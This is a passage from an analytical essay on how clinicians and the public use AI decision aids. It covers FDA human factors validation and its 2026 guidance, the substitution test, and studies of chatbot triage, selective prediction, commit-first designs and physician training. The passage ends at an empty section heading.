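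Telling people how reliable an aid is can also make their decisions worse. Strigini and Gadala point to evidence that people sometimes respond by agreeing with the aid at that rate. If a yes-or-no aid is right 80% of the time, a user who always agrees with it is right 80% of the time, but a user who agrees with a random 80% of its answers is right only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.

### Fifteen users

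After making its changes, the maker runs human factors validation testing, in which participants carry out every critical task with the final version of the device in realistic conditions. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, and considers groups distinct if they perform different tasks or have characteristics that would affect how they handle the device. A sepsis alert for doctors and nurses would probably need 30 people. Participants should not be the maker's employees. Their training should match what real users will get, and the test should come at least an hour later, sometimes a day or more, so that they forget some of it. If most users will get no training, the participants should get none either.

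The number 15 comes largely from a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, in which 60 people with varying experience tried out a piece of software. Faulkner drew 100 samples of each size from the results and counted how many of the known problems each sample revealed. The first two columns below are from that experiment. The other two give the calculated chance that at least one participant runs into a problem, which is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ if each of n participants has the same chance p of doing so.

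| Participants | Problems found, average | Problems found, worst sample | Chance of seeing a problem that affects 1 user in 10 | Chance of seeing a problem that affects 1 user in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% | 65% | 10% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% | 79% | 14% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% | 88% | 18% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% | 96% | 26% |

Testing 15 people will almost certainly expose a flaw that affects a third of users, but will usually miss one that affects one in a hundred. Faulkner's percentages are more reassuring than these calculations partly because they cover only problems that showed up among the 60 participants. The calculations are also limited because, as the FDA notes, users differ in how likely they are to meet a given problem, and nobody knows that likelihood beforehand.

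A test with 15 users is also too small to measure how consistently people use a tool. If nine of 15 doctors respond correctly to the sepsis alert, the share of all doctors who would do so could be anywhere from about a third to about four fifths. If all 15 respond correctly, as many as 18% of doctors might still get it wrong (at the conventional 95% confidence level). The FDA calls this kind of test primarily qualitative, a way to find the parts of the interface that cause problems, and sets no acceptable error rate.

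The timing of the test may be a greater weakness for AI tools than its size. Strigini and Gadala argue that a single session, often the participant's first with the device, is unlikely to reveal over-reliance or complacency, because people develop these as they adapt to a machine. The senior doctor read the alerts at first, and the habit formed over a month of false alarms, so a validation test on the first day would have recorded a careful user. Strigini and Gadala recommend that makers study device logs after release to see how behavior changes. The FDA also allows tests in real use, but warns that participants in clinical studies usually get more supervision than ordinary users.

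### Finding the root cause

When a participant makes a mistake, the testers ask afterward, in neutral terms, what happened. The FDA gives several hypothetical cases. In three of them, some participants do the right thing and others don't, yet the verdicts differ from case to case.

In one test, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient. They say the options on the screen confused them, and two participants who made no mistake report the same confusion. Although only a minority had trouble, this is enough evidence of a fault in the display for the maker to redesign it. In a second test, nobody makes the error.

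In another case, several people testing a blood-sugar meter skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They have read the warning and know about the risk of infection, but they say "that's just not how I do it." The FDA considers the remaining risk acceptable because further changes to the meter or its manual would probably not change the habit, and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk. In the third case, a participant doesn't check an expiration date because nobody expects expired parts in a test. The FDA accepts this as an artifact of the test, but warns that a maker who offers many such explanations may need to run the test again.

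Safety engineers treat divergent use as a reason to ask each person why they acted as they did, not as evidence in itself. The answers suggest whether the cause was the screen, the user's habits or the test. These answers can mislead, because people don't always notice their errors or know why they made them. A maker also can't simply blame the training, because if participants fail at a critical task, the FDA will not accept a promise of "additional training" without data showing that the training works.

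### What the FDA changed in 2026

For years it was unclear which devices needed such a test for an FDA application. A December 2022 draft guidance would have asked for one whenever a new device involved critical tasks or a modification affected them. The final version, dated May 29, 2026, is more flexible. Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that it keeps the draft's three categories of submission and adds a fourth question, Decision Point D.

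The maker first determines whether the device is a modification of an existing one (Decision Point A). If it is, the maker checks whether the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labeling have changed (Decision Point B). If none have, the application falls into Category 1 and needs only a conclusion and a short summary. For a modified device with any of these changes, the maker checks for new or affected critical tasks; for a new device, the maker checks for any critical tasks (Decision Point C). If there are none, the maker explains why in a Category 2 submission.

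If the answer is yes, the maker weighs the interface's history, its complexity and the adequacy of the existing safeguards at Decision Point D. It may conclude that it need not submit test data and explain why (Category 2), or submit a full report with validation test results (Category 3). Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* that when a modification affects critical tasks, a maker that offers reasons in place of a new test should include objective evidence that the safeguards still work. humanfactors.ca's *Decision Point D and Other Changes* lists factors that favor testing, including complex interfaces, novel technology and recent complaints that trace back to use errors.

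The FDA applied the new rules to applications from August 1. One consequence for a hospital committee is that a device that involves critical tasks can reach the market without the FDA seeing a new usability test of it. Lenz doubts this will happen often, because reviewers are used to seeing the results and may ask for them anyway.

FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a July briefing for manufacturers, describes a company that improves the algorithm of software that detects lesions in the gut but leaves the screens alone. The FDA's presenters put this change in Category 1 because the user, the interface and the labeling stay the same. They stressed that the categories determine what a maker submits, not how carefully it must work. The example assumes that a change in the model does not affect how people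 use the tool, which is doubtful. Yu and colleagues found that the size of the AI's errors predicted whether it helped or harmed radiologists, and a sepsis alert that began to raise twice as many false alarms would change doctors' habits even if the pop-up looked the same. Strigini and Gadala had already objected in 2020 that a focus on the interface draws attention away from causes such as the accuracy of the algorithm.

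At the same briefing, Anthony Maiorana, acting leader of the FDA's human factors team, declined to give a fixed definition of a complex interface, explaining that artificial intelligence and adaptive algorithms keep changing what complexity means.

The FDA addressed AI more fully in a January 2025 draft guidance. *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions* (Henry and Forton, 2026) still described the guidance as a draft in February 2026. By their account, the FDA treats a device as usable in this guidance if people consistently and correctly understand, interpret and apply its information. In the draft, the FDA also asks makers to consider over-reliance and under-reliance, and in some cases to compare clinicians using the AI with clinicians using a similar device without it. For instance, the maker of a sepsis tool should check that clinicians understand what triggered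 an alert and how confident the AI is. The maker might also display that confidence and require users to check the AI's work when confidence is low. Consistency is thus part of what the FDA means by a usable AI device, although a test with 15 people is a poor way to measure it.

### Would a colleague have done the same?

Engineers study devices before an accident, while investigators arrive afterward and often have to decide whether to discipline somebody. Many investigators use the substitution test, which the British psychologist James Reason helped to popularize in the 1990s. They imagine replacing the person with a colleague who has similar training and experience, and ask whether the colleague would probably have done the same given what was known at the time. If so, punishing the individual is pointless, because the next person in the job would probably make the same mistake. If not,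 they look more closely at the individual.

The test of whether a peer would have done the same works well when colleagues agree. Suppose a patient with sepsis goes untreated because the senior doctor closed the alert. If all the ward's other doctors habitually close it too, the fault lies in the alert or the ward. If none of them does, the senior doctor's decision needs explaining. But if four in ten would have closed it, the test gives no clear answer.

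The result of the test therefore depends heavily on which peers the investigator has in mind. In the four invented hospitals, clinicians dismissed on average between 23% and 59% of their alerts. The test would excuse a doctor for dismissing an alert at the 59% hospital, where colleagues did so most of the time, but not at the 23% hospital, where it was unusual, even though the act and the tool were the same. Records of what colleagues did in earlier weeks are better evidence than their answers after a death, when they may sincerely believe that they would have read the alert.

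When some peers use a tool correctly and others don't, one interpretation is that the individuals who don't are at fault. Six in ten colleagues read the alerts on the same ward, with the same software and patients, so it was evidently possible. Professionals are paid to do difficult things, and an employer that excused every lapse some colleagues share would have no standards left. The other interpretation is that a tool has failed if only some of its intended users can use it correctly. The FDA asks that intended users be able to operate a device without dangerous errors, and that designers accommodate the differences among those users. In its infusion example, the screen still failed even though some participants used it correctly.

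Two quite different wards can have the same average of four in ten alerts closed unread. On the first, four doctors close every alert and six read every alert. On the second, all ten doctors close four alerts in ten, probably when they are busiest. On the first ward, it makes sense to ask how the four differ from the six. They may be careless, or they may cover the most crowded beds. On the second, no group is more careful than the rest, and replacing any of the doctors would change nothing. To tell the wards apart, an investigator needs each doctor's record over many alerts and, as calculated earlier, seven or ten are too few.

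The second reading, which treats divergent use as a sign of a design problem, is the better guide for the maker, because the decision to repair a tool does not depend on whether anyone deserves blame. It has limits, since no reasonable design change would have helped with the skipped disinfectant wipe. The first reading, which faults the user, needs more evidence than divergent use alone. It holds for a particular doctor only if that doctor repeatedly departs from what colleagues do under the same conditions and understood the risk. Both readings can be true at once, so a hospital may have good reason to speak to a doctor and to call the maker about the same closed pop-up.

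### Is "abnormal use" circular?

By definition, an act is abnormal use only if the maker could not reasonably have controlled it, so a maker that argues "this was abnormal use, so our design is sound" is assuming what is in dispute.

Safety engineers can judge nearly identical behavior differently. In an example of abnormal use from the Johner Institute, a hospital technician switches off a respirator's alarms because they are distracting. Strigini and Gadala describe a user who finds a monitor's alarms dangerously distracting and sets the limits wider than the patient's condition warrants. They think the maker should deal with this, since the user is probably responding to too many false alarms or to alarms that are presented too intrusively. Both users acted deliberately and for the same reason, but the verdicts differ because Strigini and Gadala asked why the alarms were so distracting.

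The Johner Institute admits it is puzzled about why the standards committees included controllability in the definition. But without that clause, every deliberate departure from the instructions would be the user's responsibility. The Medtec China article lists departures that a maker could easily have prevented, such as a relative changing the settings on a ventilator that has no login. Under the IEC's wording, these acts are not abnormal, because a control was available, but they are hardly normal either. The article raises the concern that makers will ignore acts that fit neither category.

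The objection defeats the maker's argument but not the definition. A maker may call an act abnormal only after it has looked for controls, so it cannot use that label as a reason not to look. Others can check whether a reasonable control existed. For example, a competitor may already sell a ventilator with a login, or a trial may show that doctors are more willing to read alarms when fewer are false. The answer can change as controls become cheaper, so the same act may be abnormal use with an old device and a use error with a new one.

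According to Strigini and Gadala, the international standard suggests that testers identify abnormal use by asking participants whether they understood the correct procedure and chose to act against it. The main danger is relying on these interviews alone, because they establish intent but not whether a further change to the interface would reduce the error. The FDA handled the disinfectant wipe better. The participants had read the warning and ignored it on purpose, but the FDA still asked that second question before it accepted the risk.

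The senior doctor also ignored the alert on purpose. Because 99 of every 108 alerts were false, the committee should ask the maker which thresholds it tried and how many infected patients each would have missed. If the maker can show that every version with fewer alerts would have led to more deaths, it has a much stronger case for calling the doctor's habit abnormal. Even then, the IEC notes that abnormal use does not excuse a maker from considering controls outside the interface, and a more accurate model would arguably be one.

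## Does changing the design change how people use the tool?

A better model helps only if people can get answers from it and act on them. Most chatbots leave both steps to the user by offering an empty text box, which constrains people less than other common designs. If design substantially affects how unevenly people use a tool, results should vary widely among people using a text box and less among people using a chatbot that guides them.

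Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied members of the public using LLMs through a text box. In 2024 they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine dealing at home with a medical problem, such as a severe headache that a student developed at the cinema. Each participant got at most two of ten written scenarios, chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed the conditions that could explain each one. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used a search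 engine or went straight to a website they trusted.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as those people did and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

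These figures also give a rough idea of how much users differed. If a share p of people get something right, the chance that one of two randomly chosen people gets it right and the other doesn't is

2 × p × (1 − p)

With p at 34.5%, the chance of a difference is about 45%. The maximum is 50%, when half of the users succeed. If everyone had pasted in the whole scenario and copied the reply, p would have been about 95% and the chance of a difference about 10%. So the text box allowed nearly uniform success, but people's results varied widely.

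### Where the answers got lost

Bean and colleagues recorded whether a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

About 26 percentage points disappeared between the model's knowledge and the conversation, and at least 34 more between the conversation and the user's answer.

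To explain the earlier loss, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes. Two replies focused on a single irrelevant term ("Saudi Arabia" in one case), and in one conversation the model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

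The later loss happened when people had to choose among the chatbot's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Two participants apparently judged the advice by how it sounded, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another withheld information to test the chatbot's suggestions later, which is a sensible check but delays the answer.

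The users may not be to blame for leaving out symptoms, even though the scenario contained every one they needed. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview their patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. In the FDA's terms, telling the chatbot the relevant facts would be a critical task, and about half of the intended users in the sample failed it at the first attempt. The experiment is limited as evidence about real patients, because the participants weren't ill and earned £2.25 each. Someone with a real headache may describe it better than someone reading about one, or worse if frightened.

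### Opposite advice for the same emergency

Some of the inconsistency came from the tool. Two participants consulted GPT-4o about the same scenario, a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only the participant who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of such a bleed. GPT-4o may therefore have responded to a medically relevant difference. Its other reply was still dangerous, because the remaining symptoms also fit meningitis. Asking how the headache began would have removed this difference between the two conversations.

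LLMs can give inconsistent advice for two reasons. A chatbot normally chooses among likely next words partly at random, so it can answer the same message in different ways. It may also react to differences in wording that shouldn't matter, which is probably the larger problem here. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with another LLM playing the patient, ten times for each scenario and model. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never. Chance alone therefore caused little variation in the final choice, and most of the variation among real participants presumably came from what they typed and how they interpreted the reply.

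Newer models still react to wording. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compares LLMs with physicians on triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care), reports that even strong models change their recommendations when the patient's text varies in clinically irrelevant ways. If two nurses faithfully followed such a chatbot but their patients phrased the same complaint differently, the chatbot could give them different recommendations, and an auditor could easily conclude that the nurses were using it inconsistently.

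The maker can reduce randomness with a setting that makes the model pick the most likely word almost every time. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, a simulation with 60 invented people and 30 symptom descriptions in Japanese, reports that such settings made the answers more reproducible. The model still underestimated the urgency of cases with warning signs, so a more consistent tool would have given more users the same bad advice.

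### Chatbots that ask first

Current models know more medicine than the older ones in Bean and colleagues' experiment, but they do not necessarily ask better questions. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 later models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on cases rebuilt from real medical exchanges, in which a patient reveals the facts in stages. At stages where the right response was to ask for more information before recommending anything, the models did so 19.0% of the time, and 33.5% of the time when a short instruction told them to be brief, safe and action-oriented. When a user wrote only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", ChatGPT-5.5 gave self-care advice, then listed many emergency signs, and asked its questions at the very end. The benchmark involved no human users, and a limit on reply length may have cut off some late questions, but the results suggest that an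 incomplete first message is still a problem.

Google researchers have since randomly assigned Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom checker that differ in how they handle that message (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026, *SymptomAI*), and 13,917 users completed a conversation. The basic version let users lead, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four interviewed users before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, two with the standard questions that medical students learn and two with questions the model chose. The researchers counted a list as accurate if its top five diagnoses included one that the participant had received from a clinician. The four interviewing versions were on average about 27.6% more accurate than the basic one. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own, a difference that could be due to chance, so an interview apparently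 helps even without a fixed script.

Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what people did with it, so they addressed only the first of the two losses in the earlier experiment. Only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, and some of those diagnoses were probably wrong.

How a chatbot asks questions also affects whether people answer them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that asks users questions, developed over several small rounds of interviews. In the first round, eight of ten participants preferred a version that asked questions for at least four turns before it answered. In the second round, the replies were longer, with questions in the middle or at the end, and only one participant in ten answered any of them directly. One took them for "rhetorical questions to consider." The researchers then moved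 the answer into a separate column so that the questions stood alone.

In the final trial, 130 people tried both this chatbot and a plain one on their own health questions. The redesigned chatbot asked a clarifying question in its first reply in 87.7% of conversations, and the plain one did so in 8.0%. People found the redesigned chatbot more helpful and better suited to their situation but had no clear preference about which one to use in the future. Sayres and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and because they changed both the layout and the model's behavior, they can't separate the effects of the two changes.

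Conversations averaged 4.5 turns with the questioning chatbot and 3.7 with the plain one. Their length also varied more from person to person. Based on the published confidence intervals, the standard deviation was about 2.9 turns with the questioning chatbot and 2.5 with the plain one, so the spread grew roughly in proportion to the average.

Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, come closest to isolating the effect of design. They gave 802 American adults a chatbot to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Everyone used the same model and screens, and only the chatbot's hidden instructions differed. The control instructions told it little more than to stick to health topics, avoid medical advice and keep a summary. The other versions told it to gather the patient's history, explain what to expect,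 answer questions, and draw up topics to raise with the doctor, in that order.

Clinicians who didn't know which version they were reading rated 67.2% of the guided conversations as comprehensive preparation, compared with 50.6% of the others. Among participants who answered a survey, 73.8% of those with the guided version felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those without it. By the formula above, the chance that two users would differ on whether they felt prepared fell from about 49% to 39%. This drop follows automatically from the higher average, since a yes-or-no outcome varies less as its rate moves away from 50%.

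In other respects, people differed as much as before. Participants abandoned the preparation in 42.5% of the guided conversations and 41.1% of the control ones. Of the 5,960 people who had signed up, only 1,656 started a conversation, and instructions to the chatbot could not have affected the rest. Clinicians' ratings of the conversations were also not significantly related to how well prepared participants felt.

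### A tutor that holds back the answer

Schools can test how people perform once the tool is gone, which medicine can rarely do. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani et al. (2024) gave high-school students GPT-4 for math practice. Some used GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, the same model prompted to give hints but not the solution. A comparison group had no AI.

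An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports nearly a thousand students in three grades and sessions that covered about 15% of the curriculum. Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss.

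PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students with GPT Base copied its answers, including flawed ones, without understanding them, while students with GPT Tutor had to ask for help and attempt the problems themselves. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, described the ordinary chatbot as "an answer machine" for students who want to finish their homework. PsyPost also reports that students with GPT Base misjudged how much they had learned.

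The headline figures are all differences between averages, so they do not measure whether the students in either group became more alike. The plain chatbot may even have made its users more alike, if most of them copied.

GPT Tutor held back answers, but its prompts also contained the correct solution to each problem and teachers' advice on common mistakes. This material probably explains much of the gain in practice scores, and somebody had to prepare it for every problem. A school that only tells a chatbot not to give answers may benefit less.

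### An AI that stays silent

Under selective prediction, a tool withholds advice that is likely to be wrong and tells the user it has done so. The appeal is that users can't over-rely on advice they never see. Engineers usually evaluate such tools by simulation and assume that a person who gets no advice decides as they would without the AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians were asked to treat hospital patients in acute respiratory failure, which is commonly caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. A patient may have any combination of the three, and each calls for its own drug. Every clinician handled nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, about half of the clinicians saw the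 AI's score for each cause. The rest saw the same scores except where the AI was wrong, when they saw a message that the model "defers to you". They had to confirm that this message expressed no opinion about the patient before they could continue.

The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so their tool could withhold every wrong score, along with a few correct ones for realism. A real product can rely only on its own uncertainty, so it would do worse. The table covers the decisions for which the tool would withhold its advice.

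| | No AI | Advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the bad advice fixed the overtreatment but not the undertreatment. Clinicians missed about as many needed treatments when the AI withheld its advice as when its advice was wrong, and significantly more than when they had no AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may take a missing score as a sign that the patient doesn't have the condition, or that the causes with a visible score may come to mind more easily than the one without.

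The researchers also looked at subgroups, and this is the only redesign so far whose published figures show who gained. The numbers are each group's change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with its own performance without AI.

| | Advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | −10 | −8 |
| Physician assistants and nurse practitioners | −18 | −5 |
| Had used clinical decision support before | −9 | 0 |
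| Had not used it before | −12 | −9 |

Bad advice had hurt the assistants and nurse practitioners 8 points more than the physicians. Selective prediction, which withheld that advice, shrank the gap to 3 points in the other direction. But the gap between experienced and inexperienced users of such tools grew from 3 points to 9, and missed treatments rose by 13 points among the inexperienced and by 2 among the experienced. The study was too small to test these differences formally, and the experienced group was also older and included a larger share of men and physicians. Even so, an average across all users would have hidden that the design change narrowed the gap between professions and apparently widened the one between experience levels.

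### Making people answer first

Commit-first interfaces ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. The idea is that someone who has already thought about a problem will notice when the advice is odd. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this design and two others, a delay before the advice appeared and a button people had to press to see it. They asked 199 people to decide which ingredient of a meal to replace to cut its carbohydrates. People who used one of these three designs followed wrong advice less often than those who immediately saw the advice with an explanation.

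Participants disliked the designs that worked best. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, benefited more than others. So over-reliance fell on average, but differences between users probably grew.

Later tests with professionals are less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice took no longer, but they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more attached to it, so they resisted good advice as well as bad.

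*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders with 70 clinicians and a chatbot built for diagnostic reasoning. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average and those who gave their own first scored 82%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. When the AI is usually right, a commit-first design has little over-reliance to prevent.

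### How much of the blame does design deserve?

People who blame the design can point to Tan and colleagues' trial. The two groups' chatbots differed only in their hidden instructions, and the better instructions left 17 more people in every hundred feeling ready for their appointment. Chance decided which chatbot each person got, so laziness or poor training can't explain the difference. The failures were also easy to foresee. Sayres and colleagues needed only about ten people to discover that users ignore questions in the middle of a long reply, so even a small usability test would have revealed the problem. Changing hidden instructions also costs the maker almost nothing.

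A redesign can be well worth making and still leave users almost as different as they were. If half of a large group used each version of Tan and colleagues' chatbot, the average would be 65.4%, and the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with that average is 0.654 × 0.346, or about 0.226. The difference between the versions would contribute 0.084², or about 0.007, which is 3% of the total. The other 97% would come from the people, their appointments, the course of each conversation and luck. The 3% figure understates the importance of design, because a yes-or-no outcome always contains a lot of luck.

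The other part of the reply is that the fixes have drawbacks. Commit-first interfaces discourage people from taking good advice, and selective prediction leaves patients untreated. Even a short prompt can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. When Hua and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to be brief, safe and action-oriented, the rate at which it failed to recommend needed care fell from 23.3% to 5.5%, but the rate at which it recommended unneeded care rose from 43.1% to 56.9%. Questions take up the user's time, and not everyone wants them. Some of the participants who preferred Sayres and colleagues' plain chatbot said they weren't trying to narrow anything down. The maker of a general chatbot has to serve those people too, and an empty text box suits them fairly well.

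Neither side is entirely right, but some design changes have smaller drawbacks than others. Interviewing users before giving medical advice takes a few minutes, and a maker can limit the interview to people who describe symptoms. If a chatbot for patients lacks this interview and its users get uneven results, the design deserves much of the blame. Uneven results are much weaker evidence of a fault when every known alternative trades missed cases for false alarms, as with an AI that shows or withholds doubtful advice, because a careful maker might have chosen the same design.

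The Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health changed several things at once when it redesigned its AI tool, so its results can't isolate the effect of design either. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that inadequate teaching partly explains their own result, since a single on-screen confirmation may not have been enough for clinicians to understand what the AI's silence meant. Clinicians who had worked with such tools before were hardly misled by the silence.

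## Can training make people use the tool well?

If earlier experience kept some of the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study from misreading the AI's silence, a course might protect the others. People who favor training argue that professional tools take skill. A first-year student hears less through a stethoscope than a cardiologist does, and we don't blame the stethoscope. The argument is stronger for a chatbot, because nurses use it to check doses, teachers to plan lessons and lawyers to draft contracts, and the maker can't design for every one of those tasks. People with different levels of skill will get different results from such a tool, and on this view the way to narrow the gap is to teach them.

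*Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, guidance from Health Education England, which oversaw National Health Service staff training at the time, lists five habits that lead clinicians into error. Clinicians may accept AI advice uncritically, distrust it despite good evidence, ignore alerts after too many false ones, welcome advice that matches a hunch, or reject advice that contradicts it. The people interviewed for the guidance wanted training to help clinicians notice these habits in themselves.

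Health Education England also reports that most healthcare workers don't know enough about AI models to ask useful questions about them. One of its examples is a tool that predicts a high risk of prostate cancer for a patient whose unusual medication may change how the prostate looks on a scan. A clinician who knows about the drug and what information the tool uses has good reason to discount the prediction. If the tool's maker never considered the drug, nothing on the screen will help the clinician see the problem.

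According to the same guidance, experts tend to question AI advice, while juniors and people working outside their specialty tend to accept it. A course would therefore have to make the experts less skeptical and the others more so. The interviewees thought such attitudes would be hard to change, except after the AI had performed badly or an incident had occurred. Besides teaching, Health Education England recommends well-calibrated alerts and careful timing of the AI's advice.

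### Access without lessons

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All of them could use their normal references, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4, with no training in how to use it. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

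The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% with a prompt the researchers had refined. Access to GPT-4 didn't make scores more uniform either, as the middle half spanned 21 points in both groups.

Goh and colleagues suggest that hospitals could teach clinicians to write better prompts, or could build ready-made prompts into their software, which would make much of that training unnecessary. The trial supports both ideas equally well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that nobody tested whether poor prompting explains the small gain. The physicians may also have stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions. Those who already used chatbots more than once a month scored about 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, and the others gained nothing.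 This is only weak evidence that skill matters, because there were so few physicians.

The benefit may also depend on the task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial at the same three institutions, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients' care, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that the gain was 6.5 points and that physicians with GPT-4 spent about two more minutes per case.

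### Twenty hours of lessons

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), and colleagues have since run two trials with physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI. According to LUMS, the course lasted 20 hours and covered how to recognize when the AI is wrong.

In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians trained to use LLMs each diagnosed up to six written cases. Half were randomly assigned to have access to GPT-4o and scored 71.4% on average, while the other half had only conventional resources and scored 42.6%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points, compared with 2 in the American trial.

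The trial measured how much access to an LLM helped trained physicians. Both groups had taken the course, so the larger gain can't be credited to the training. Physicians with a chatbot scored about the same in the two countries, 71% in Pakistan and 76% in the other. Those without one scored 43% and 74%, so the Pakistani physicians may have gained more simply because they had more room to improve. The model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it. The physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases, though, which Qazi attributes to warning signs and context that the AI missed.

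The other trial tested whether physicians trained in AI follow its bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The researchers conclude that wrong advice induces automation bias even in people who have learned about it.

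The 14-point drop doesn't quite prove that. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026) describes the drop as relative to unassisted physicians, but the comparison group had good advice from ChatGPT. A physician who spots a planted error still loses the help that a correct recommendation would have given. In the earlier trial, that help added 27.5 points per case, so losing it in three of six cases would lower the average score by about 14 points. A group that caught every error might therefore have shown the same drop. The match is partly luck, because the cases or the grading probably differed between the trials.

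The spread of the scores is more informative about inconsistency. The standard deviation was 19.7 points with sound advice and 30.5 with flawed advice. If the physicians given flawed advice did as well on their three unaltered cases as the comparison group did, they averaged about 62% on the three altered ones, with a standard deviation of about 35 points. Part of this spread is presumably because some planted errors were easier to spot than others. Even so, physicians who had taken the same course seem to have performed very unevenly when the tool was wrong, much as Yu and colleagues' 140 radiologists did after identical onboarding.

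Comparing each physician's answers before and after they see an LLM's advice gives a cleaner measure of how often they follow bad advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) did this with 46 physicians. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the LLM, but when a physician had been right and the LLM was wrong, the physician resisted the wrong advice only 64.6% of the time. They resisted it 35% of the time when they judged that a cited source supported the LLM's answer, compared with 92% without such a source. Courses commonly tell people to check the sources. This doesn't protect them from a wrong answer whose source looks convincing, but it is still good advice, since supporting sources also made physicians much more willing to accept correct answers.

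### Short lessons

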